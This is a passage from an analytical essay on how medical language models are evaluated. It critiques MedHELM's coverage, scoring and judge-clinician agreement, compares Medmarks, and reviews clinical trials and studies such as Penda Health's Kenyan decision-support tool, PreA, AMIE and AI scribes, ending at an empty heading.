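The researchers looked for at least one benchmark for each subcategory. They found 19 existing ones and made five more by adding instructions and marking rules to medical datasets that nobody had used this way. They built the other 13 from scratch, mostly using patient records. One of the new benchmarks uses care plans by health workers in Nigeria, and another uses counselling conversations from India.

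Sixteen of the benchmarks are public, seven are gated and 14 are private. The split differs greatly between categories:

| Category | Tasks | Benchmarks | Public | Gated | Private | Models' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 30 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Clinical note generation | 19 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Patient communication and education | 28 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.76–0.89 |
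| Medical research assistance | 25 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 19 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.53–0.63 |

Some articles still give the lower totals from the preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), which had 35 benchmarks, 14 of them public. For the journal version, the researchers added two public benchmarks to the clinical knowledge subcategory, which already had more benchmarks than any other. Both were evidently sets of exam questions, because the only public benchmarks in that subcategory are four such sets.

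### How much of the list the benchmarks test

Bedi and colleagues say MedHELM covers all 22 subcategories, but 15 have only one benchmark. If each benchmark tests one task, the suite directly tests at most 37 of the 121 tasks, or 31%. The four exam-question sets all test the same task, answering medical knowledge questions, so the maximum is actually 34 tasks, or 28%.

This estimate is rough because some benchmarks cover more than one task. MedAlign, for example, contains varied instructions about long patient records, such as summarising an asthma care plan or showing a patient's vital signs from the past three months.

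Coverage of administration is especially thin. Three of its five benchmarks test whether a model can decide if a patient should be referred to a hospice, a particular clinic, or an ear, nose and throat specialist. The other two involve assigning billing codes and checking whether a condition was present when the patient arrived.

The researchers assign the billing benchmark to finance, the clinic referral benchmark to workflow, and two others to care coordination. That leaves only the hospice benchmark for the fourth subcategory, "scheduling resources and staff". Its tasks are scheduling staff, managing inventory and equipment, coordinating facilities, and monitoring the institution's performance. Judging whether a dying patient qualifies for hospice care is not one of these tasks, so the claim of full coverage is wrong for at least one subcategory.

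The suite also leaves out some of the work that motivated it. The paper's introduction describes prior authorization letters, in which a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment, as overlooked by researchers, but none of the five administrative benchmarks involves writing one.

A benchmark may also test only the easier part of a task. In DischargeMe, the model receives a scan report and text from a finished discharge summary, then writes either the section on the hospital stay or the instructions for the patient. For the man with chest pain, a doctor would already have found the switch to clopidogrel among the pasted notes, so the model would only have to repeat it.

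Several benchmarks are also small. The one for matching patients to clinical trials has 86 items, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The counselling benchmark has 67 conversations.

### What the scores show

Bedi and colleagues tested nine models, the newest from February 2025, and maintain a public leaderboard for later ones. The published scores are now a poor guide to which model a hospital should buy, but they are more useful for seeing how the suite works.

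DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini came first, each with a win rate of 66%. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model scores at least as well as a rival on the same benchmark. It makes differences look large because a win by one point counts as much as a win by fifty. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with a win rate of 23%, but its average score was 0.68, 0.07 below DeepSeek R1's 0.75.

The MedHELM researchers conclude that models are best at writing notes and communicating with patients, and worst at administration. The scores don't establish this, because the categories use different marking rules. A jury marks all six note-writing benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 5, and it rarely gives low marks, averaging about 4.2 overall and 4.9 for clarity. A clearly written note that was completely wrong and left out everything important could average 2.3, with 1 for accuracy, 1 for completeness and 5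 for clarity, while a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about a referral scores zero.

The billing-code benchmark also lowers the administration scores. The nine models' F1 scores on it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Leaving it out would raise DeepSeek R1's average for administration from 0.61 to 0.69, almost the same as its 0.70 for clinical decision support. Hospitals should know that models do poorly on billing codes, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well they handle scheduling or referrals.

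The instructions can also affect scores. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate values such as risk scores, and MedHELM's instructions require them to reply with only the number. This may favour reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which can work through a calculation before they reply.

Bedi and colleagues also argue that a model's rank on general tests can't reliably predict its medical ability, noting that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on LM Arena, a general leaderboard, to the 44th on MedHELM. But LM Arena ranked 224 models and MedHELM only nine, most of them near the top of the general leaderboard, so some of the nine were bound to fall to a much lower percentile. Among the six models with a listed rank on both, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from fourth to sixth. The rank correlation for these six is about 0.54, so in this small group the general ranking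 helped somewhat to predict the medical one.

### Running other developers' models on private data

A developer who wants a score on MedHELM's private benchmarks submits a model through the project's public code repository. The Stanford team runs the model inside its own secure computing environment, so the developer never receives the patient records. The team then posts the results on the leaderboard.

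This protects patients, but it means outsiders depend on the team's time and budget. Testing one model on the whole suite cost between $805 and $1,850 at May 2025 prices.

Outsiders also have some reason to doubt the questions in one private benchmark, CDI-QA, which asks whether a patient had a certain condition on admission to hospital. The nine models scored between 47% and 60% on these yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. The questions may simply be hard, but the notes may not contain the answers, or the answer key may be wrong.

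The published example from CDI-QA asks whether a patient had an acute kidney injury. The reference answer is yes, but the findings mentioned in the note are severe sepsis, pneumonia and positive blood cultures. The researchers may have shortened the note for publication. CDI-QA is not public, so readers cannot check this by reading a sample of its items.

Bedi and colleagues suggest that the private benchmarks can also show whether results on public data hold up on data no model has seen. This is difficult because the public and private benchmarks test different tasks. If a model does well on public exam questions and badly on private referrals, it may have memorized the exam questions, or it may be bad at referrals. NOHARM's design is better for this comparison because its public and private items come from the same test.

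Some models also can't be tested on private benchmarks for technical reasons. MedHELM tested three small open-weight models that a hospital could run on modest hardware, but only on the public and gated benchmarks, because the longest patient records needed more memory than the computers available outside the cloud had. A hospital that can only use small local models therefore has no published MedHELM scores for them on four of the five administrative benchmarks.

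### A suite made only of open tests

Medmarks, from Warner and colleagues, is a suite of 30 open benchmarks. Nineteen have checkable answers and 11 require free-text responses. The team tested 61 models in 71 configurations.

When test questions are public, other people can find mistakes in them. For Medmarks, a practising physician reviewed samples from four public question sets and found many questions that nobody could answer as written. One MedQA question refers to a missing photograph of a woman's nails. A MedMCQA question about the angle of a dental blade has the options "A", "B", "C" and "D", with no angles. Another asks for the concentration of an eye drug and gives four numbers without units. MedHELM uses both MedQA and MedMCQA, so the same kinds of errors probably affect its scores. Warner and colleagues don't say how common such questions are.

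A suite that is easy to run can also compare many more models. MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 50.2% on the checkable benchmarks, compared with 46.1% for the general-purpose model it came from. This would interest a hospital that has to run models on its own computers. But the checkable benchmarks consist largely of multiple-choice questions, and Nananukul and Kejriwal found that two versions of MedGemma lost the most marks without the answer options, so some of the advantage may come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

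The team also varied the test conditions on MedCalc-Bench by giving models a calculator or letting them run short programs. Some models improved a great deal, while others did worse. In 13 cases, Gemini 3 Pro's tool returned the right answer but the model submitted a different one. A low score on medical calculations can therefore mean that a model is bad at arithmetic or at using tools, and these problems need different solutions.

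Medmarks's openness limits its coverage. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that it relies heavily on single questions and has few tests of safety or fairness. It has no benchmark on referrals, and its closest equivalent to billing work is a set of 6,000 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis codes. A model might have to identify what the code I21.11 means, but it wouldn't have to read the notes of the man with chest pain and decide that I21.11 applies and the old code for type 1 diabetes doesn't.

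LongHealth, the suite's main test of long patient files, uses invented patients and was among the easiest benchmarks, with average scores above 80%. MedAgentBench is closer to hospital work because it simulates a record system, but the team used only 300 cases and calls the results preliminary.

### Open or private tests

Bedi and colleagues keep data private to protect patients and avoid contamination, while Warner and colleagues want tests that outsiders can repeat. The better approach depends on the task. Medical knowledge, conversations with patients and the reading of research papers can all be tested with public material, so keeping those tests private would do little except protect against contamination. Referrals and billing depend on real records, so an open suite can hardly test them.

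With approval from the data's owners, outsiders can already run 23 of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks. Bedi and colleagues propose making synthetic versions of the private ones, which would let outsiders check the instructions and the marking, though not the real answer keys. Other hospitals can also add private benchmarks. If a second hospital built a referral test from its own notes and it ranked the models in a similar order, that agreement would be better evidence than either hospital's result alone.

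### Why free text limits coverage

Many of MedHELM's 121 tasks end in a piece of writing, such as a progress note, a letter to an insurer or a reply to a patient, but only 13 of its benchmarks require free text. The rest have fixed answers that a computer can check.

Cost is one reason. Running GPT-4o mini on the entire suite cost about $39, but having the jury mark its free-text answers cost $766, nearly 20 times as much. Both figures are upper estimates based on the longest replies the models could have given.

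Test designers therefore have an incentive to turn a job into a question with a fixed answer. A clerk who processes a referral has to read the letter, notice that a test result is missing, chase it up and book the right clinic. In MedHELM's version, the model only has to say whether the patient meets the clinic's criteria. A yes-or-no answer takes almost no effort to mark, but the question leaves out most of the clerk's job.

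The other reason is that someone has to check how well the judges mark. HealthBench's judge has a rubric of specific points for each conversation, but MedHELM uses one general set of criteria for each benchmark. A jury that marks visit notes well may be bad at marking operation reports, so its marks need to be compared with clinicians' marks for each new kind of writing. Bedi and colleagues made this comparison for two of MedHELM's 13 free-text benchmarks.

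### How well MedHELM's jury agrees with clinicians

Twenty clinicians rated 56 answers on the jury's three criteria. Thirty-one of the answers were notes written from a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and 25 were replies to patients' questions. The researchers then compared the ratings using the intraclass correlation, which measures how far raters agree about which answers are better. For two sets of ratings, the version they used is:

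ICC = (variation between answers − disagreement between raters) / variation between answers

Suppose the jury gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 points, and the clinicians give the same answers 3, 5 and 4. Both rank the same answer last but disagree about the best. The variation between answers is 1.5 and the disagreement is 0.5, so the ICC is (1.5 − 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67, whereas complete agreement would give 1.

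The jury's ICC with the clinicians was 0.47, and the average between pairs of clinicians was 0.43. The researchers also tried two older automatic methods. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer, and BERTScore estimates how similar the two are in meaning.

| Answers | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
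| 31 visit notes | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 25 replies to patients | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The evidence is too weak to support Bedi and colleagues' conclusion that the jury agrees with clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other, and can therefore replace much of their work. The jury's agreement score of 0.47 has a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.69, so its true agreement could be almost nil or fairly good. On visit notes, counting shared words came closer to the clinicians' ratings than the jury did, and on replies to patients, BERTScore was slightly ahead of the jury. With so few answers, these differences could also be due to chance.

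The comparison between 0.47 and 0.43 also favours the jury, because the researchers compared the jury with the average rating of several clinicians, but compared each clinician with one other clinician at a time. An average is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. A fairer test would compare each clinician with the average of the others.

An ICC of 0.47 also sounds better than it is. This version of the measure describes the reliability of the two sets of ratings combined, which is higher than the ordinary correlation between them. If both sets vary by the same amount, the correlation is:

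correlation = ICC / (2 − ICC) = 0.47 / 1.53 ≈ 0.31

At that level, the jury's ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in the clinicians' ratings.

The check also can't show whether the jury is too generous, because the researchers first adjusted the ratings so that strict and lenient raters had the same average. A jury that gave every answer one point more than the clinicians did would still get a perfect ICC. Model judges can be too generous. When Warner and colleagues chose judges for Medmarks, they found that Gemini 3 Flash gave such high numerical scores that they used a different model for numerical scoring.

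MedHELM's researchers also flagged faulty reference answers in two benchmarks and found that the jury's average scores were about the same whether or not the reference was faulty. They take this as a sign that the jury is robust, but it could also mean that the jury makes little use of the reference answers. In that case, it may miss facts that are in the reference but missing from the model's answer.

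The check is small, but it gives some support for using the jury to compare models across hundreds of answers, because random errors in individual marks tend to cancel out. It gives much less support for trusting the jury's mark on any one discharge summary. It also doesn't rule out a consistent bias, which would remain even with more answers. The three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) were among the nine models tested, and a judge may favour answers written in its own style.

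### Model judges in other medical studies

Most other studies check their judges even less. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used model judges in health care. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Of the 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first.

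A second review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), used different search terms and found 134 studies. Seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. In the studies that compared LLM judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied greatly between tasks.

These studies also covered a narrow range of subjects. Li, Li and colleagues put 54 of the 134 under clinical decision support, and most of the rest under clinical text, medical knowledge or communication. They had no category for hospital administration. Someone writing a benchmark for letters to insurers would find little earlier evidence on whether a model can grade such letters.

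Li, Akhtar and colleagues see higher agreement for structured documentation (0.82–0.93) than for complex reasoning (0.47–0.71). The pattern is plausible, but the studies used different measures of agreement, so the ranges aren't directly comparable. MedHELM also doesn't fit the pattern. Their review uses MedHELM's 0.47 as an example of complex reasoning, although the jury was marking visit notes and replies to patients. Agreement on the visit notes, which are documentation, was only 0.31.

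The review also counts 49 clinicians as contributors to MedHELM, which places it among the five studies with the most expert involvement. Of these, 29 reviewed the list of tasks, and only the other 20 checked the jury.

Both reviews found that researchers rely heavily on OpenAI's models as judges, using them in about 73% of the studies in the first review and 67% in the second. MedHELM's mixed jury is a sensible but unusual precaution, since only 18 of the 134 studies combined several judgments into one score.

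A mixed jury doesn't help if all its members lack the same knowledge. Suppose a model writes that the man with chest pain became breathless because of heart failure, when the real cause was ticagrelor. If none of the judges can identify breathlessness as a side effect of the drug, the summary may get full marks for accuracy. Giving the judges outside evidence, such as drug references or extracts from the patient's record, might prevent this, but only six of the 134 studies provided any.

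Researchers can look for such gaps by planting errors in two copies of the man's summary. One copy could give the wrong date for a flu jab, and the other could wrongly list ticagrelor as his current drug. Researchers could then check that the judge deducts more for the second. According to Li, Akhtar and colleagues, none of the 49 studies tested whether a judge could tell minor errors from dangerous ones.

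## Trials and observation in clinical care

If a model's summary wrongly says that a man with chest pain is taking ticagrelor, the harm depends on what people do next. His doctor may correct the summary before signing it, or a pharmacist may query the prescription. A benchmark can't measure this because it scores only the model's answer. A study in clinical care can show whether people ask the right question, notice errors and act on good advice, and whether patients do better as a result.

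Such studies also avoid some of the difficulty of getting data, because the model reads each record as part of the patient's care and nobody has to release a dataset. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, inside a European university hospital's own network. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, mainly to find information and get help with documents. These figures show that clinicians wanted the tool, but they don't measure whether its answers were right, which someone still has to check by reading the records.

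### Members of the public using chatbots

An Oxford-led experiment provides the clearest evidence on whether test scores predict results with real users, though it used written scenarios rather than live care. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one of ten medical situations, such as being a student with a sudden, very severe headache. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was often an internet search. Participants then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

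When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as people without a chatbot but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The conversations show where the correct answers got lost:

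| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 points when they had to get the facts from a person. Users and models both contributed to the drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A good doctor would have asked for them. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

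The share of cases with a correct condition fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, even though the right condition had already appeared on the participant's screen. The models' suggestions may have contributed to this loss, since they averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so they mostly couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. A model that gave fewer suggestions and explained which was most likely might have helped them more.

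Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions and found almost no correlation between the models' scores and how well participants did. With roughly 24 questions per scenario, chance would weaken any correlation, but it can't explain cases in which a model scored over 80% on the questions and its users scored below 20%.

Simulated patients were also a poor substitute for real participants. Language models playing the participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they struggled with different scenarios.

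The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or worse if they panicked. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at getting missing facts from users.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training rather than a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the clinician types during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell for a moderate concern. For a serious concern, it shows a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. When choosing the model, Penda put speed, which few benchmarks measure, ahead of stronger reasoning, because advice is useless once the patient has left the room.

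*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to 57 clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with visits to 49 who didn't. (The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Their ratings showed 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

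This is good evidence that the tool improved the notes, but weaker evidence that it improved care. The reviewers saw only what clinicians had written, so a tool that prompts them to write more can make the same care look better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead of physicians, its ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors, which suggests that using a model as the judge would have exaggerated the benefit.

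*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomized trial at the same clinics. The trial measured treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or an emergency referral. These occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Zimmerman, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others.

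The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n = 7.84 × 1.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 1.5 is the trial's adjustment for similar results among patients of the same clinician. The researchers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 3,500 patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would take about 26,000 per group. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions, simulations suggested that the trial would need more than 100,000 patients in total, and the researchers decided not to extend it.

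The notes did show better diagnoses and treatment plans. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off. Deaths matter more than notes, but researchers can more easily trace a change in notes to the model.

### Bad advice and ignored advice

The Kenyan trial also helps to separate the model's failures from the clinicians'. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. The panel may not have known every reason for a decision, but clinicians clearly left much of the good advice unused.

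Korom and colleagues had seen the same problem earlier, in the first month of their study, when clinicians who could see the red alerts corrected only slightly more of the problems than colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, after which they acted on more alerts. The randomized trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain its weaker result.

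Clinicians also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics (probably Penda's) in 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of these, 67 ended up in the final notes. The tool also led clinicians to remove an existing risk completely in 118 cases, so it appears to have prevented more dangerous errors than it added, though this count ignores their severity. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), nearly half of the harmful recommendations were for inappropriate drugs, and follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

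The model's advice was usually sound, as benchmarks had suggested, but the benchmarks did not test whether clinicians would follow it. Penda used only GPT-4o, so these studies cannot show whether a model with higher benchmark scores would have helped patients more.

### Chatbots that interview patients before an appointment

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without a referral. A chatbot called PreA, built on a model the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini, asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

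Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the PreA chatbot on their own, at 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41. But those patients also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time for doctors, not patients. Specialists rated PreA's reports more than twice as highly as the comparison group's reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients who used PreA also found communication easier, though patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their answers.

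The researchers detected no difference in the doctors' clinical notes, which they take as evidence that doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. This result could also mean that the chatbot had little effect on treatment. The trial didn't measure whether patients' health improved.

In an earlier simulation, this version of PreA did better than one with extra training on local conversations between doctors and patients. The hospitals used only the version that did better, so the trial can't show whether it is also better in practice.

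Google's AMIE, a similar system built on Gemini 2.5, allows a better comparison of simulation with practice. It had already matched or beaten doctors in consultations with actors playing patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 real patients before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but judged the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cheaper.

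The simulations therefore predicted AMIE's diagnostic skill better than its ability to plan care for a particular patient. The comparison probably favoured the doctors, who saw AMIE's conversation and then met the patient. The study also had no control group, so it can't show that patients benefited from talking to AMIE. It excluded people with mental health complaints and those who could take part only by phone.

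### Doctors working with models

Combining studies gives no firmer answer about whether models help doctors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians working with and without a model. In two of them, combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions rose by an average of 4.88 percentage points. But the expected results in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, which is too wide a range to guide a hospital. Three studies that measured time showed no overall saving. Documents written with a model's help were better, but had factual error rates of about 26–36%.

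These mixed results may arise because features that help doctors accept good advice also make them accept bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on written questions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When physicians thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they switched from a wrong answer to the model's correct one 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support. But when they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, they resisted it only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without such support.

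Whether supporting citations are useful overall depends on how often the model is right. Let q be the share of cases in which the model is right and the doctor wrong, out of all cases in which exactly one of them is right. Citations help if:

0.43 × q > 0.57 × (1 − q)

This is true when q is above 57%. The calculation assumes that the citations caused the whole difference, although questions with good sources may differ in other ways. But it shows why the same feature could help doctors who use a strong model and harm those who use a weak one.

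### Notes, messages and other paperwork

Some of the tasks that benchmarks neglect now have more evidence from live care than diagnosis does. This is recent. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, searched for studies of models in routine use up to April 2025 and found only four:

| Task | Main result |
|---|---|
| Answering patients' questions at hospital reception | Patients had to repeat questions in 3.2% of cases, down from 14.4% |
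| Supporting group therapy | Dropout was 23 percentage points lower |
| Drafting replies to patients | Clinicians used 20% of the drafts |
| Extracting data from records | Transcription took 80.7% less time |

Artsi and colleagues' count of four is probably too low, since Chen and colleagues found 19 randomized trials up to September 2025. The search by Artsi and colleagues required phrases such as "real-world application" or "deployment", which many trial reports may not contain.

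The study of patient messages shows why quality scores for drafts can mislead. Clinicians spent no less time on their inboxes, but reported a lower workload. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a later study of the editing. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the longest to edit individually, but scheduling details took the most editing time in total because changes to them were so common. A benchmark that tests only medical accuracy would miss the scheduling errors.

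The largest body of evidence concerns AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial of two scribes with 238 physicians. Compared with usual care, Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Physicians reported similar levels of inaccuracy in both, so accuracy alone probably wouldn't have predicted which one saved time, though the difference in time saved could also be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits.

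Other studies found modest time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that more than 1,800 users at five American hospitals spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, though these clinicians weren't randomly chosen. A randomized trial described in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* found that scribes saved about 22 minutes and made diagnosis codes for billing more accurate. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence on time savings as low-certainty.

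The way researchers analyse a trial can also make a tool look better than it is. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* discusses a trial of PEACH, a tool for paperwork before surgery. PEACH didn't significantly reduce documentation time overall. In 26 of the 272 cases, doctors were supposed to have PEACH but didn't use it, and the researchers counted these cases in the group without it. If doctors skipped the tool when a case was complicated, counting the cases this way would make the comparison group look slower.

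The best recent evidence on discharge summaries still comes from old records. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which physicians reviewed 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini. Although the title calls it a trial, nobody used the model's summaries in care. Reviewers were 22.2 percentage points more likely to approve the model's summaries with few or no edits than the clinicians'. They gave 26.2% of the model's summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or wrong information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries.

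This is a strong result for the model, but a quarter of its drafts still carried a notable risk. The reviewers had the full records and were assigned to look for errors, but a tired doctor might find the draft for the man with chest pain well written and sign it with ticagrelor still on the drug list.

### The limits of trials

Trials are slow compared with how quickly companies replace models. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025, and its results were published in June 2026, when the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-5.5 Instant instead of GPT-4o. The trial's estimate of how often the tool gives unsafe advice is therefore out of date. Its finding that clinicians ignore many good alerts may hold for longer, because a new model doesn't change how busy they are.

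Trials also take a lot of staff time. Brodeur and colleagues needed about seven months to complete 100 conversations at a clinic with some 40,000 patients, and raised the payment to participants from $25 to $50 because recruitment was slow. A physician watched every conversation in case it became unsafe.

The results may not apply elsewhere. Penda's clinics are private and urban, and had regular audits and feedback before the trial. The tool might help more in a clinic with lower standards, or less in one where the internet connection often fails. PreA's effect on consultation times may be smaller in countries where specialists already receive detailed referral letters.

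Even a large trial can miss rare harms. The Kenyan reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool among 4,693 patients. By the usual rule for studies that observe no events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 4,693, or about 0.06%. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so at that rate the tool could seriously harm about four patients a week.

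## What wider testing would require

Trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every task and every new model, so hospitals also need better tests they can run before using a model in care. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test, but rarely together, and they have tried some parts only on scans or outside medicine.

### Choosing the tasks

No hospital is likely to test all 121 tasks on MedHELM's list at once. A rough way to rank them is to estimate how much harm a model's errors could do in a year:

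yearly harm = times done × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per error

Suppose a model drafts a hospital's 20,000 discharge summaries a year and makes a serious drug error in 1% of them. If doctors miss 30% of those errors, 60 patients are left with a wrong drug list. The model also books 200,000 appointments a year and gets 2% wrong, and staff miss half of those mistakes, which leaves 2,000 bad bookings. If a wrong drug list does 50 times as much harm as a bad booking, the summaries should be tested first, because they do 3,000 units of harm against 2,000 for the bookings. If it does only 10 times as much, the summaries do 600 units of harm and the bookings should be tested first.

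These numbers are invented, and a real hospital wouldn't know the error rates before testing. It could start with guesses, test 30 cases of each task, then concentrate on the tasks that looked worst. Thirty cases will usually miss a rare error, so a task in which one mistake can kill should stay a high priority whatever the first results are. The weights for harm are also a matter of judgement, and schedulers and patients know about harms that doctors rarely see.

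The tests a model needs also depend on how much freedom it has. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels: explaining general facts, extracting and combining information, recommending, and acting under supervision. For the man with chest pain, a model might explain what a stent is, list his drugs, recommend clopidogrel, or prepare the order for a doctor to sign. Each level needs the tests for the levels below it plus new ones, such as whether an agent leaves a record that someone can audit. The levels are only a rough guide to danger, though. A summary that lists the wrong drug could do as much harm as a bad recommendation, and a busy doctor may check it less carefully.

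### Cases from many hospitals

A model can do well in one hospital and badly in another. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that a model in a brain tumour project was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. That model read scans, but clinical notes probably differ between hospitals at least as much as scans do.

Adding hospitals therefore often helps more than adding cases. If each hospital contributes the same number of cases, the margin of error for average accuracy is roughly:

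margin = 1.96 × √(s² / h + p × (1 − p) / n)

Here h is the number of hospitals, n is the total number of cases, p is the average accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy between hospitals. Suppose p is 80% and s is 10 points. The margin is about 20 points with 300 cases from one hospital, but about 8 points with 30 cases from each of ten hospitals, which takes the same amount of marking. The formula assumes that the hospitals are a random sample, but those that volunteer are often large teaching hospitals.

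Small groups of patients need extra cases. If a tenth of a test's 300 patients are children, the score for children is based on only 30 cases. A designer can include 100 children instead and give each one less weight in the overall average.

Testing in other languages is also feasible. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard* includes the same medical tasks in English, Italian, Slovak, Slovenian, Polish and Greek, with several wordings of each task so that a score depends less on one set of instructions. But a Boston discharge summary translated into Polish still describes American care, so a Polish hospital would need Polish notes too.

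### Answers when doctors disagree

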